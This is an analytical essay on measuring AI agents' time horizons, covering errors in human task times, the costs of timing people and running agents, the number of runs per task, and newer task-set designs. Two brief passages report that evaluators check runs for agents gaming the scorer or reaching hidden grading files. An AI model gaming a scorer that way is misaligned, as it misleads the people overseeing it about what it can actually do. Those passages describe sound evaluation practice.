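| Source of the human time | Log standard deviation | 80% range for a task rated at 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 1.05 | 2.1 to 31 hours |
| One success | 0.78 | 2.9 to 22 hours |
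| Two successes | 0.55 | 3.9 to 16 hours |
| Four successes | 0.39 | 4.9 to 13 hours |

An estimate has about 1.8 times the variance of a single attempt ((1.05/0.78)²). The true gap may be smaller, because Barry treated the times from successful attempts as the truth when judging the estimates, so the 1.05 may include some of the error in those times.

For tasks of several days, though, both figures are probably too low. They come from tasks that people could finish, while METR relies on estimates mainly where nobody finished or nobody tried. An expert estimating how long a three-week project would take has less experience of similar tasks, and no measured time to check the estimate against. Time limits also cut off the slowest attempts, so people's times look more alike than they are.

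Independent errors of this size matter less for a whole set of tasks than for any one task. If all 31 long tasks in TH1.1 had estimated times with a log standard deviation of 1.05, their typical length would have a 95% margin of error of a factor of about 1.45, which is smaller than the factor of two that the choice of tasks often produces. But a few researchers with the same habits may have made many of the estimates, and a shared tendency to guess high would not average out. When METR prepared TH1.1, it had to correct the human times of 26 tasks that it kept from TH1.

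### Why the longest estimates tend to be too long

Independent errors can still bias a horizon at the top of the range, because the tasks with the longest recorded times include some that are very long and some whose estimates are too high. Suppose the true lengths of possible tasks follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on one hour, with 95% of them between about 3 minutes and 19 hours. If estimates are as noisy as Barry found, a task estimated at 16 hours would typically take about 6.4 hours. If the 16 hours came from four successful attempts instead, the task would typically take about 13.4 hours.

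This assumes that experts judge each task without considering how rare 16-hour tasks are. Experts who allow for that would make less extreme guesses, and the bias would be smaller.

An agent that passes a task listed at 16 hours that really takes much less gets credit for work it didn't do. In the middle of the range, times that are too long and times that are too short roughly cancel out. An agent near the top has few longer tasks to offset the overestimates, so its 50% horizon comes out too high. The 80% horizon tends to come out too low for most agents, because failing a hard task with too short a time looks like a surprising failure on an easy one.

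Barry tried to correct for this with a method called SIMEX, short for simulation and extrapolation. Nobody can remove the noise from the existing times, but it is easy to add more. Barry created 200 altered versions of the data at each of several noise levels, calculated the horizons again and fitted a curve to the results:

new horizon / original horizon = e^(bλ)

Here λ is the amount of added noise relative to the noise already in the data, and b measures how strongly the horizon responds. Setting λ to −1 gives an estimate of the horizon without noise.

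The correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. With private tasks only, the horizon fell by 26%, to 5 hours 20 minutes. Overall, Barry estimates a reduction of 25% to 40% with METR's usual curve. The correction also brought the curves Barry had tried much closer together. It barely changed the 50% horizons of agents released before Claude Opus 4.5.

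These results are very uncertain. When Barry added as much noise as the data already contained, 95% of the simulated horizons for Opus 4.6 increased by between 0% and 150%. It is risky to extrapolate from the average of such scattered results to data with less noise than any simulation had, and Barry could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

Barry also ran a cruder check by lowering every time above eight hours to exactly eight. This reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, so a few greatly inflated estimates can't account for the long horizons. The drop isn't evidence that the original times were wrong, because shortening tasks would lower horizons either way. The cap is little help in distinguishing a 12-hour horizon from a 40-hour one, since it removes the information that would separate them.

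### What happens when failed attempts count

ErnestScribbler examined how people's failures affect the horizons, a question Barry had left open. When the November 2026 reanalysis counted failed attempts, the human times grew longer and the agents' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. This means that agents have been passing longer tasks than METR thought.

This correction moves the horizon in the opposite direction from Barry's. If noisy times lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40% and failures raised it by 28% to 47%, the result would be about 9 to 13 hours, close to the published 12. The effects may not roughly cancel like this, because the two analyses used different methods and nobody has estimated both effects in one model. But they might, so Barry's lower figure shouldn't be treated as the corrected horizon.

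In the reanalysis, random errors in the human times had much less effect than systematic ones. The random errors widened the confidence interval by 14%, which would turn a margin of error of a factor of 2 into a factor of about 2.2. ErnestScribbler found a factor of 2.3 for a systematic error, close to the 2.2 implied by Barry's standard deviation of 0.78. Doubling times hardly changed with either kind of error.

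Errors in estimated task times could still distort the recent trend. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out in the discussion of METR's method that most of the longer tasks have no measured times. If the estimates for those tasks are systematically too long, they raise the horizons of the newest agents but not those of older ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in early 2025, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours a year later, which implies a doubling roughly every 3.3 months. If overestimated task times had doubled the 12-hour figure, the true doubling time would be about 4.6 months. The trend could also be distorted if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

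### What a measured time costs

If a task takes a skilled person 40 hours and an evaluator expects 60% of attempts to succeed, getting three successes will take an expected 3/0.6 = 5 attempts. If every attempt lasts 40 hours, that one task will take 200 hours and cost $20,000 at $100 an hour.

The 60% success rate is close to the rate on HCAST, where most tasks were much shorter. The next table shows the expected cost for other success rates and pay rates.

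| Success rate | Hours of work | At $50 an hour | At $100 an hour | At $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 133 | $6,700 | $13,300 | $20,000 |
| 60% | 200 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| 40% | 300 | $15,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 |
| 20% | 600 | $30,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 |

The highest and lowest pay rates come from METR's productivity research, which first paid developers $150 an hour and later $50. Becker and colleagues believe the cut changed who took part. Saving two thirds of the cost isn't worth it if the best engineers stop applying, because the remaining participants would take longer and fail more often.

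Some of the assumptions make the $20,000 too high and others make it too low. If people who fail give up halfway through, the cost falls to $16,000. But the 40-hour human time is a geometric mean, and the evaluator pays for the ordinary average, which is about 36% higher, or 54 hours, with a log standard deviation of 0.78. Five attempts of that length would cost about $27,000, before any bonuses or the wages of the staff who recruit people and review recordings. Five attempts also produce three successes only about 68% of the time. For a 90% chance, the evaluator would need to budget for seven attempts.

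Timing three tasks once each may be a better use of money than timing one task three times. The typical length of the tasks would be equally uncertain either way (0.78/√3 = 0.45), but the evaluator would have three timed tasks to give to agents instead of one. However, each task's time would be noisier, which adds to the bias at the top of the range. The evaluator would also need the extra tasks, which are expensive to build.

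Rein could recall only that paying people for HCAST had cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and possibly low hundreds of thousands. At $100 an hour, the 2,529 hours behind the whole 2025 paper would cost about $250,000, which is consistent with the upper end of that range. Rein expected the cost to become a serious obstacle once tasks took people weeks or months.

Timing people took researchers' time as well as money. Another commenter under *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* wrote that researchers spent several person-years collecting human times for HCAST and RE-Bench, and that the collection was still incomplete. Kwa wrote that building and timing tasks were both "super expensive", so METR did only as much as it needed for a sufficiently solid result.

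Cost also influenced the tasks METR gave people and agents. A single mistake has serious consequences in very few of them, partly because METR would need more attempts at such tasks to time a successful one. Mistakes can matter more in real projects, so this saving makes the test less realistic. METR's newest task set relies on estimates of difficulty as well as timed attempts, and Kinniment and colleagues cover both in an appendix.

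Detecting a twofold difference between two agents' horizons takes about 130 long tasks when both agents attempt the same ones. Timing people on 130 tasks of 40 hours, at $20,000 per task, would cost $2.6 million and take 26,000 hours of people's time, about ten times the hours METR collected for the 2025 paper. Twenty people working full time would need more than seven months, while the leading models' horizon on TH1.1 had been doubling every four months or slightly more.

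## What it costs to build the tasks and run the agents

Paying people to attempt a long task is only part of its cost. Evaluators also pay to find, build and repair the task, to keep it secret, and to run each new agent on it. Runs averaged about $2 in a large 2025 study, but by October 2026 the strongest agent on a test of hard computer tasks cost almost $400 a run. An evaluator with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between running agents more often on the same tasks and building more tasks.

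### From an idea to a working task

A long task goes through roughly six stages before an evaluator can rely on it.

1. Idea. The work must take a person days, be hard to split into separate parts and end in a result that a program can check. AI models have been little help here. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.
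2. Environment. A developer packages the code, data and tools so that every run starts from the same state.
3. Scorer. The developer writes tests that the agent can't see, and usually a reference solution to prove that passing them is possible.
4. Trial by a person. At METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, Lee calculates, a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.
5. Repair. Trial runs expose unclear instructions and faulty scorers. METR removed or revised 68 of TH1's 170 tasks when it prepared TH1.1.
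6. Secrecy. METR keeps most of its tasks private. It tests open models only through providers that don't retain the data.

Only the cost of the human trials is well documented. METR published TH1.1 without giving hours or a budget for the other five stages. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents 77 tasks that agents carry out through a command line, doesn't give them either.

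A METR researcher's personal post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million. At $50 an hour, 3,200 hours would cost $160,000. The $1 million figure is plausible if specialists charge $150 an hour, 40% of attempts fail and slow attempts raise the average time by about a third. The post leaves out the cost of developing the tasks.

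To make tasks cheaper to develop, Li and colleagues based 30 of theirs on working scientific or engineering software, which they ran on many inputs. The agent gets six examples of the software's behavior and has to write a program that behaves the same way on three hidden examples. The original software is the reference solution, so nobody has to invent a project or solve it by hand.

The savings have drawbacks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 24 of these 30 tasks but only 13 of the other 47, so the cheaper tasks were already close to saturation for the best agent when they came out. Tasks made the same way may also resemble one another, in which case each one adds less precision. Li and colleagues grade difficulty by how well AI models score, so an evaluator who wanted a time horizon would still have to time people doing the tasks.

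### What an evaluation takes at METR

METR first gets access to the new model and finds out how it behaves. It then tries the model on a small development set, where staff choose a control program and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. After that, it starts the main test, with six independent runs per task and about 1,000 in all.

Completing and checking those runs usually takes METR at least one to two weeks, although the runs themselves should in theory finish in about a day. METR often has to restart some because its computing infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Staff then check whether the model had enough tokens and whether it gamed the scorer in any run. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, people flag others by hand, and several reviewers examine the flagged runs before settling the grades.

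METR also lacks the staff to test every model. After its May 2026 update, its results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

Longer tasks will add to this work. If the infrastructure has a 1% chance of breaking in any hour, a three-hour run finishes undisturbed 97% of the time, but a 40-hour run only 67% of the time. Reviewers also have more to read. In tests by Li and colleagues, agents called the model an average of 262 times per task. The team audited successful runs for access to hidden grading files and replaced the affected results with clean reruns.

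### The price of a run

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine tests of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight of the leaderboard's tests at roughly $800.

Even at these prices, only nine of the 54 models in the leaderboard's later data appear on every test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) attributes the many missing combinations of model and test to the expense of agent evaluations.

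Li and colleagues limited each agent to three hours per task to save money. The average cost was $48 per task. The table shows four of their 15 models, each run once per task. A pass means a score of at least 95%.

| Model | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Cost of all 77 tasks | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan hy4 | 4.4 million | $4 | $285 | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.2 million | $32 | $2,471 | 17 |
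| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.5 million | $68 | $5,205 | 32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4 million | $397 | $30,581 | 37 |

GPT-6 Astra used 18% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol, so nearly all of the sixfold difference in cost comes from the price per token. Six runs per task, METR's usual number, would have cost about $183,000 for GPT-6 Astra alone. Li and colleagues used list prices without the discounts providers give for recently processed text, so actual bills could be lower.

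Renting hardware can cost as much as the model. *ResearchGym* (2026), a set of machine learning research tasks, estimates that one run of the full test costs more than $300 in model fees and another $360 for graphics processor time.

Costs rise faster than the length of a run because the model rereads the history of its work at every step. If each step adds s tokens to that history, the model has read

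s(1 + 2 + … + n) = s × n(n + 1)/2

tokens after n steps. Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly quadruples the reading. Under this formula, the three hours of a run would account for 11%, 33% and 56% of the cost. Li and colleagues measured 18%, 31% and 51%.

The cost of runs lasting several days has to be extrapolated from shorter runs. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $664 per failed task, and failed runs usually lasted the full three hours. A 24-hour run would cost about $5,300 if cost grew in proportion to time, and about $42,000 if it grew with the square of time. The true cost should be well below $42,000, because a model can read only a limited amount of history at once and discounts make rereading it cheaper.

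Stopping runs sooner saves money but changes the results. A one-hour limit would have cut spending across all 15 models by 82% and lost 42% of the successes. It would also have moved Hunyuan hy4 from fourth place to ninth, because that model pauses for a long time between steps. GPT-6 Astra passed 36 tasks at one of the half-hourly checks and would have lost only two of them. So a short limit may be enough to measure the leader, but it underrates slower agents.

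Limits on tokens have a similar effect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents need more computation for tasks that take people longer, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. In AISI's tests of hacking skills, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds five points, going from 40% to 60% takes four doublings, or 16 times as many tokens.

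When AISI measures time horizons, it caps each run at 2.5 million tokens, less than a tenth of the average in Li and colleagues' test. AISI says that without the cap, agents succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The cap also keeps the test cheap, but it makes the results understate what agents can do. In a separate hacking experiment, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and thought performance would probably improve with more. A time horizon is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the token limit, especially for long tasks.

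### Why tasks lose their value

An evaluator has to recover the cost of a task before the task stops being informative. The task may leak if someone posts it or its solution online, or if a company stores the data from a test. AI companies may train on it or on close imitations. Agents may also become good enough to pass it every time.

It is hard to confirm that a task has leaked or that a model was trained on it. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell sharply when METR's public tasks were left out, but METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. Private tasks are less likely to leak, but outsiders can't inspect them for faults.

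New tests stop separating leading models sooner than they used to. MMLU, a multiple-choice test published in 2020, still separated them in 2023. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that cost about $100,000 to make, was very hard for AI in early 2024 and close to saturation about a year later, according to the METR researcher's post. That is about $8,000 per month of useful life. TH1.1 had been in use for only weeks when METR called for longer tasks.

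In June 2026, METR chose 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the abilities of Claude Mythos 5 (METR, 2026). The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR couldn't establish a bound. It concluded that it would need more hard tasks that were ready to use.

The longer a task takes to build, the more it costs per month of useful life, as a rough calculation shows. Take a 40-hour task, a leading agent with a 12-hour horizon and a success curve with a slope of 0.6. The agent has a 33% chance of passing. If its successors' horizons double every 131 days, as on TH1.1, the chance reaches 50% in less than eight months and 70% in about 16. Suppose the task costs $20,000 and is useful until the chance reaches 70%. If it were ready immediately, it would cost $1,250 per useful month. If it took ten months to build, only about six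 useful months would remain, at more than $3,000 each.

Ten months is a realistic time for building a whole task set. METR released its sets in March 2025, January 2026 and November 2026, about ten months apart. At the TH1.1 pace, horizons grow almost fivefold in that time, so developers who start today have to aim for tasks far beyond what the best current agent can do.

Timing people on tasks also becomes more expensive as agents' horizons grow, because the people have to work for longer. The leading agent's horizon doubles every 131 days, so the price of one human attempt at a task of that length does too, which is about a sevenfold increase per year.

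A task that the best agents always pass can still help to measure cheaper or weaker agents, and failures on it can reveal unreliability. Evaluators can also spread its cost over many agents while it remains in use. METR's results page lists eight models added between 3 February and 8 May 2026.

### The best number of runs per task

Suppose a task costs C to build and time, one run costs K, and an evaluator has a budget B for testing one agent. With r runs per task, the budget pays for

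m = B/(C + rK)

tasks. Substituting this into the formula for the variance of a success rate gives

variance = p(1 − p)/B × (C + rK) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/r)

The best r makes the product of the last two brackets as small as possible. Multiplying them out leaves two terms that depend on r: rKρ, the cost of extra runs, and C(1 − ρ)/r, the benefit of averaging out chance. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

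r = √((C/K) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

More runs per task are worthwhile when tasks are expensive to build, runs are cheap, or results vary a lot between attempts at the same task. The budget affects how many tasks to build but not the best number of runs per task.

If a task costs $20,000, a run costs $500 and the within-task correlation ρ is two thirds, the most efficient number of runs per task is √(40 × 0.5), or about 4.5. These prices are assumptions, but $20,000 is a reasonable cost for timing people on a 40-hour task, and $500 is not far above GPT-6 Astra's average cost per run.

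If ten agents share each task, the task's cost per agent falls to $2,000 and the best number of runs to √(4 × 0.5), or about 1.4. The next table shows what a total budget of $1 million would achieve for an agent with a true success rate of 50%.

| Runs per task | Tasks, one agent | 95% margin | Tasks, ten agents | 95% margin for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | ±14.1 points | 40 | ±15.5 points |
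| 2 | 47 | ±13.0 points | 33 | ±15.6 points |
| 4 | 45 | ±12.7 points | 25 | ±17.0 points |
| 6 | 43 | ±12.7 points | 20 | ±18.6 points |

With one agent, two to six runs per task give almost the same precision. With ten agents, going from two runs to six reduces the number of tasks the evaluator can afford from 33 to 20 and makes every estimate less precise. An evaluator building long tasks for many agents should therefore plan on one or two runs per task and spend the rest of the budget on more tasks.

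The best number of runs per task is less sensitive to ρ than to the price of a run. With ten agents, it falls from about 2.3 to 1.2 as ρ rises from 0.44 to 0.75. At the average price of $48 per run that Li and colleagues found, it is 4.5 even when ten agents share the tasks. Evaluators can afford to repeat cheap runs on short tasks several times while running expensive long tasks only once or twice.

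Paired comparisons between agents justify slightly more runs per task, because pairing doesn't cancel out the luck in each run. If the agents' true success probabilities have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks, the best number of runs per task in the ten-agent example rises from 1.4 to 2.

Running each task six times, as METR does, may be reasonable. Once a task set exists, the money to build it is already spent, and extra runs are the only improvement an evaluator can make right away. Most of METR's tasks are also short and cheap to run. Evaluators need repeated runs to measure how consistent an agent is. An evaluator with new multi-day tasks could run most of them once or twice and a random subset six or more times, to measure consistency and estimate ρ.

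If the cost of a run grows faster than its length, while the cost of timing people grows in proportion to task length, the best number of runs will fall further as tasks get longer.

### More tasks or other kinds of measurement

Lee would ideally like METR to add tasks that take people 40, 80 and 160 hours, which he thinks would keep the test useful for at least a couple more years. That estimate assumes horizons double every six or seven months. At the TH1.1 pace, the leading horizon would grow from 12 to 160 hours in about 16 months.

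Spending more would make the estimates substantially more precise. Suppose an evaluator funds 130 independent long tasks at $20,000 each and runs ten agents twice on each task at $500 per run. The total cost would be $3.9 million, or $390,000 per agent. The margin of error on each success rate would be about ±8 percentage points, compared with ±15 for 31 tasks with six runs each. Near the middle of the new range, with a slope of 0.6, the error in a horizon would shrink from a factor of 2.7 to about 1.7. Halving the margin again would take four times as many tasks.

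A larger set of similar tasks would still leave out work that depends on colleagues and changing goals. Lee argues that such work becomes more important as tasks get longer, so the abilities evaluators can measure may increasingly differ from the ones people care about.

In the post, the METR researcher accepts that better tests are part of the answer but expects the problem to get worse, partly because agents may saturate a test before its developers finish it. The researcher also considers experiments with people, forecasts and surveys of experts, and outside auditors with access to companies' private information, but finds problems with all of them. Experiments can take months, forecasters may not know enough, and outsiders may distrust a company's survey of its own staff. Anthropic had relied on such a survey, of 16 researchers, in deciding that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level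 remote researcher.

Once someone has timed a task, evaluators can give it to any number of agents without paying a person to do it again. METR's pilot study of people working with AI needed only one task, but the organisers would have to recruit more participants for each model they added. Assuming 20 people work eight hours each at $100 an hour, each new model would add $16,000 in pay, which is less than the price of one long task in the example above.

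A commenter under the researcher's post suggested using unsolved problems, such as open questions in mathematics. These avoid the cost of timing people and can't have a solution in the training data. But once someone publishes a solution, a later model may have learned it, so evaluators have to give each problem to all the models they want to compare at about the same time. The results also can't contribute to a time horizon, because there is no measure of how long the problems take people.

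The choice depends on how soon someone needs an answer. A large shared set makes sense for tracking progress over a year or more, provided its longest tasks are well beyond current agents when development begins. A company deciding whether to release a model next month can't wait for new tasks. For Claude Mythos 5, METR combined its 38 tasks with a separate research task, past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. It judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, although it could not rule that out from the tasks alone.

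## Task sets designed for day-long and week-long work

Evaluators have too few long tasks to measure agents well on work that takes days. Agents fail too few of these tasks, and too few people have finished them. Each task also yields only a pass or a fail after many hours of work. Newer designs each reduce at least one of these problems but introduce another weakness.

| Design | Problem it eases | New weakness |
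|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks, as in METR's TH2 | Agents pass most of the old tasks | The longest human times are the least certain |
| Rebuilding existing software | Long tasks with good scorers are scarce | The tasks resemble one another |
| Partial credit | A pass or fail carries little information | Progress is not completion |
| Estimated human times | Timing people is expensive | A shared error shifts every horizon |
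| Linking many tests | No single test suits every agent | One ability score has to fit very different tests |
| Adaptive choice of tasks | Many runs have predictable results | Agents no longer attempt the same tasks |

### METR's TH2

TH2, METR's task set of November 2026, adds longer tasks, which should mainly lower the upper bounds of the intervals around horizon estimates. For example, an agent that passes 70% of its runs on 14 tasks of 16 hours has an implied horizon of 66 hours if the slope is 0.6, with a 95% range of 16 to 623 hours. Adding 14 tasks of 160 hours, of which the agent would pass about 37%, narrows the range to roughly 21 to 205 hours, even though the slope must then be estimated from the same results rather than assumed.

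The improvement depends on the times assigned to the new tasks. If the 160-hour tasks really took people 80 hours, the same passes and failures would imply a horizon of 43 hours instead of 66. TH2 relies partly on estimates of difficulty, so errors in task times could affect its results more than sampling error does.

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or 110 days, across TH1.1 and TH2. At that pace, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with about sevenfold at the TH1.1 pace of 131 days. Changing the task set can shorten the estimate by itself, as the move to TH1.1 did, so the shorter doubling time doesn't show that progress has sped up.

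Joining two task sets into one trend is difficult for the same reason. The move to TH1.1 lowered GPT-4's horizon but raised GPT-5's, so no single factor could have converted the old figures to the new ones. If the longest tasks in TH2 are easier for agents than their human times suggest, the newest horizons will be too high and the older ones will hardly change. A doubling time of 3.6 months means 6.7 doublings over two years. If the last horizon were twice as high as it should be, there would have been only 5.7 doublings, and the true doubling time would be about 4.2 months.

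METR also tested work that needs judgment. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. At designing new AI evaluations, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but METR's staff found none of the AI designs useful. If both results are right, the bar is lower than what METR's researchers would want to use.

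Judgment tasks cover work that an automatic scorer can't grade, but each result takes an expert's time. Small samples also make the results very uncertain. If none of 20 designs were useful, the true share of useful designs could still be as high as 14%. A change in verbal grade over a year is a much weaker basis for a trend than a horizon measured in hours. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

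METR's report also includes an index called MCI, and an appendix describes how METR models it. In principle, an index of ability can include tasks that nobody has timed, which a time horizon can't. But an employer can't tell from a ten-point gain on an index what work an agent can now finish.

### Rebuilding existing software

Epoch AI's MirrorCode turns existing software into long tasks. The agent has to rebuild a program, and the program's own tests determine whether the copy works. A working solution and its tests already exist, and these are two of the most expensive parts of a long task to create. Evaluators can vary the difficulty by choosing larger or smaller programs.

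Li and colleagues used a similar method for 30 of their 77 command-line tasks, and GPT-6 Astra passed 80% of those but only 28% of the rest. Its odds of success were about ten times as high on the rebuilding tasks. If both groups took people equally long, a success curve with a slope of 0.6 would give the agent a horizon 50 times as long on rebuilding tasks as on the others. Nobody timed people on either group, so some of the gap may exist because the rebuilding tasks were shorter. But an evaluator who filled the upper end of a test with rebuilding tasks could greatly overstate an agent's horizon for other software work.

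Rebuilding a program may suit agents because the original shows almost everything the new one should do. An engineer starting a new product has to find out what users need, choose between designs and discover which requirements conflict. If the original code is public, agents may also have seen it in training. Private programs would reduce that risk, but they are harder to obtain.

The similarity of the tasks also reduces their statistical value. If results on 30 rebuilding tasks have a pairwise correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. The 30 tasks then provide less evidence about software work in general than eight independent tasks would.

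Existing software also doesn't show how long a person would need to copy it. The years a team spent on a program include design decisions, abandoned features and meetings, none of which a person copying it would repeat. Line counts give only a rough estimate. A 10,000-line program would take 100 working days at 100 lines a day, but only 20 at 500 lines a day.

The pass mark also affects the result. A copy that passes 297 of 300 tests succeeds under a rule that requires 95% and fails under one that requires every test. The three failures might be trivial formatting differences, or they might corrupt a user's data.

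### Partial credit and milestones

Under pass/fail scoring, an agent that completes nine tenths of a week-long project gets the same result as one that can't start it. Evaluators can distinguish the two by giving partial credit, either by recording a numerical score, such as the share of tests passed, or by dividing the project into milestones and counting how many the agent reaches.

Two hypothetical agents, A and B, attempt tasks with ten stages that they must complete in order. A has a 70% chance of completing each stage it reaches, and B has an 80% chance. A finishes the whole task in 0.7^10, or 2.8%, of runs, and B in 0.8^10, or 10.7%. The average share of stages completed is the sum of the chances of completing at least one stage, at least two, and so on up to ten, divided by ten. The last column gives the number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between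 the agents, if each attempts a separate set of tasks, each once.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Tasks per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task finished | 2.8% | 10.7% | 155 |
| Average share of stages completed | 23% | 36% | 80 |

Partial credit halves the number of tasks needed because most runs end in failure and the agents fail at different points. The reduction is much smaller when agents finish more often. With five stages instead of ten, A finishes 17% of tasks and B 33%, and partial credit reduces the number needed only from 111 to 101. Both calculations assume that all tasks are equally hard. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the results also depend on which tasks are in the set, and partial credit doesn't remove that uncertainty.

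One agent can also have a higher average score than another but a lower completion rate. An agent that finishes only the first nine of ten stages in every project scores 90% but completes no projects. An agent that completes four projects in five and makes no progress on the fifth scores 80%, but most employers would prefer the second agent.

Even a sensible scale can hide a difficult last step. If agent B's chance of completing the final stage, where it has to make all the parts work together, were 20% instead of 80%, its completion rate would fall from 10.7% to 2.7%. Its average share of completed stages would fall only from 35.7% to 34.9%. Long projects often leave integration until late, so evaluators shouldn't infer completion rates from progress in the early stages.

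Milestones can also change what a task measures. If an evaluator gives the agent ten separate instructions and lets it start each part from a correct version of the previous one, the result is ten short tasks by METR's definition rather than one long task. Checking milestones without telling the agent about them avoids this, but it penalises an agent that solves the problem a different way.

WeirdML, a collection of 17 unusual machine learning problems, is an example of graded scoring. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts each score into a pass or fail at thresholds of 25%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95%, so an agent that scores 80% passes at three thresholds and fails at two. Each threshold also has its own figure for the time a person needs to reach it. In one problem, which involves writing a program that recognises a shape among scattered points, reaching 95% accuracy takes longer than reaching 25%.

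The 17 problems yield 85 combinations of problem and threshold. With five runs per problem and four estimates of every human time, each agent has about 1,700 data points. These are far from independent, because one run supplies 20 of them. The uncertainty estimates account for this by resampling whole problems, so their sample size is still 17.

The horizons were also inconsistent across thresholds. GPT-5's horizon was shorter at the 90% and 95% thresholds than at 25% and 50%, even though each threshold had its own estimated human time. *WeirdML Time Horizons* suggests this may be because agents have a large advantage where a person would spend hours writing routine code, and a smaller one where a person needs a clever idea. The time estimates could also be off by different amounts at different thresholds. In either case, changing the mix of thresholds would change the overall horizon.

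### Estimating human times instead of measuring them

The WeirdML analysis avoided the cost of timing people by having GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 estimate how long each problem would take a person. The prompts specified a median AI researcher who worked alone without AI help and could submit only five solutions for scoring. The models also received examples of AI-written code for the problem, with their scores.

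The resulting horizon was 37.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (95% interval 21.6 to 62.4) and 14.5 hours for GPT-5 (8.6 to 24.1). These intervals are narrower than METR's for leading agents because the hardest thresholds have estimated human times of weeks or months, so the data include failures on very long tasks. But the intervals reflect only which problems were in the set, not errors in the human times, and would be just as narrow if every human time were five times too long.

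The estimates may well be too long, and the four models sometimes disagreed by more than a factor of ten. Before looking at the models' answers, the analyst had estimated times for three of the problems. Those times were about a third of the models' estimates at the 25% threshold and an eighth at the 95% threshold. The analyst was fairly sure that the models overestimated the times for the higher thresholds, because someone with weeks to spare might label data by hand or work out how the puzzle's creator had generated it.

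Adjusting all the times to match the author's estimates made the horizons three to eight times shorter, which puts Opus 4.6 between about 5 and 13 hours. That is close to METR's 12 hours, but the post calls the agreement probably a coincidence. The adjustment also widened the differences between thresholds. Nobody has timed people on these problems, so there is no way to tell from the data which set of times is better.

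The trend is more dependable. Horizons doubled every 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8) with the original estimates and every 5.7 months (interval 4.4 to 6.8) after the adjustment. However, the models' estimates seem to be least accurate for the hardest thresholds, which matter most for the newest agents.

AI estimates of human time carry another risk when the estimator sees how AI systems performed. If it assigns long times to problems that AI systems often fail, their success rate will appear to decline neatly with human time, even if people would find those problems easy. An evaluator can avoid this by leaving AI results out of the prompt, but the estimator then has less information.

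Experts' estimates of task length are also imprecise. Barry recalled in an online comment being told that about 60% of estimates for some METR tasks fell within a factor of three of the measured times. Barry's later analysis implies about 70%. For a task estimated at 40 hours, the 80% range for the measured time is roughly 8 to 213 hours using the first figure and 10 to 153 hours using the second. METR's public data mark which human times were measured and which were estimated, so analysts can check whether the two groups give different time horizons.

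A practical compromise is to estimate how long every task takes people and to time people on a random subset. With one successful completion of each of 30 randomly chosen tasks, researchers can measure the average error of the estimates to within a factor of about 1.6, with 95% confidence. If each attempt takes 40 hours at $100 an hour and 60% of attempts succeed, this would cost about $200,000. Timing the same 30 tasks three times each would triple the cost and reduce the margin only to a factor of 1.5.

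The subset of tasks to time has to be chosen at random, because evaluators tend to have measured times for the tasks that people can finish, and those are poor evidence about the estimates for harder tasks. A correction based on the random subset would be most useful for the length of the time horizons, since ErnestScribbler found that errors in human times hardly affect the doubling time.

### Linking many tests on one scale

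No single test separates all agents, because early models fail the hard tests and recent ones pass everything on the easy tests. Item response theory allows an evaluator to combine them. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that an agent passes an item is

σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the agent's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discriminability, which determines how sharply success rises with ability. The evaluator estimates all three from a table of results, which can have many gaps.

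Agents that take more than one test let the evaluator place the tests on a common scale. Suppose an agent passes half of an easy test and 12% of a hard one, and both tests have a discriminability of 1. Since σ(−2) is 0.12, the hard test is two units more difficult than the easy one. If a newer agent takes only the hard test and passes half of it, its ability is two units higher than the first agent's. The statistical model predicts that the newer agent would pass 88% of the easy test, so the evaluator doesn't need to run the easy test on it.

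The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this approach to whole benchmarks. It gives each benchmark a difficulty and a discriminability, and each AI model a capability score. As Nguyen and Fithian explain, the index doesn't tie capability to an outside measure such as human time. It can therefore combine many benchmarks, but its scores are harder to interpret.

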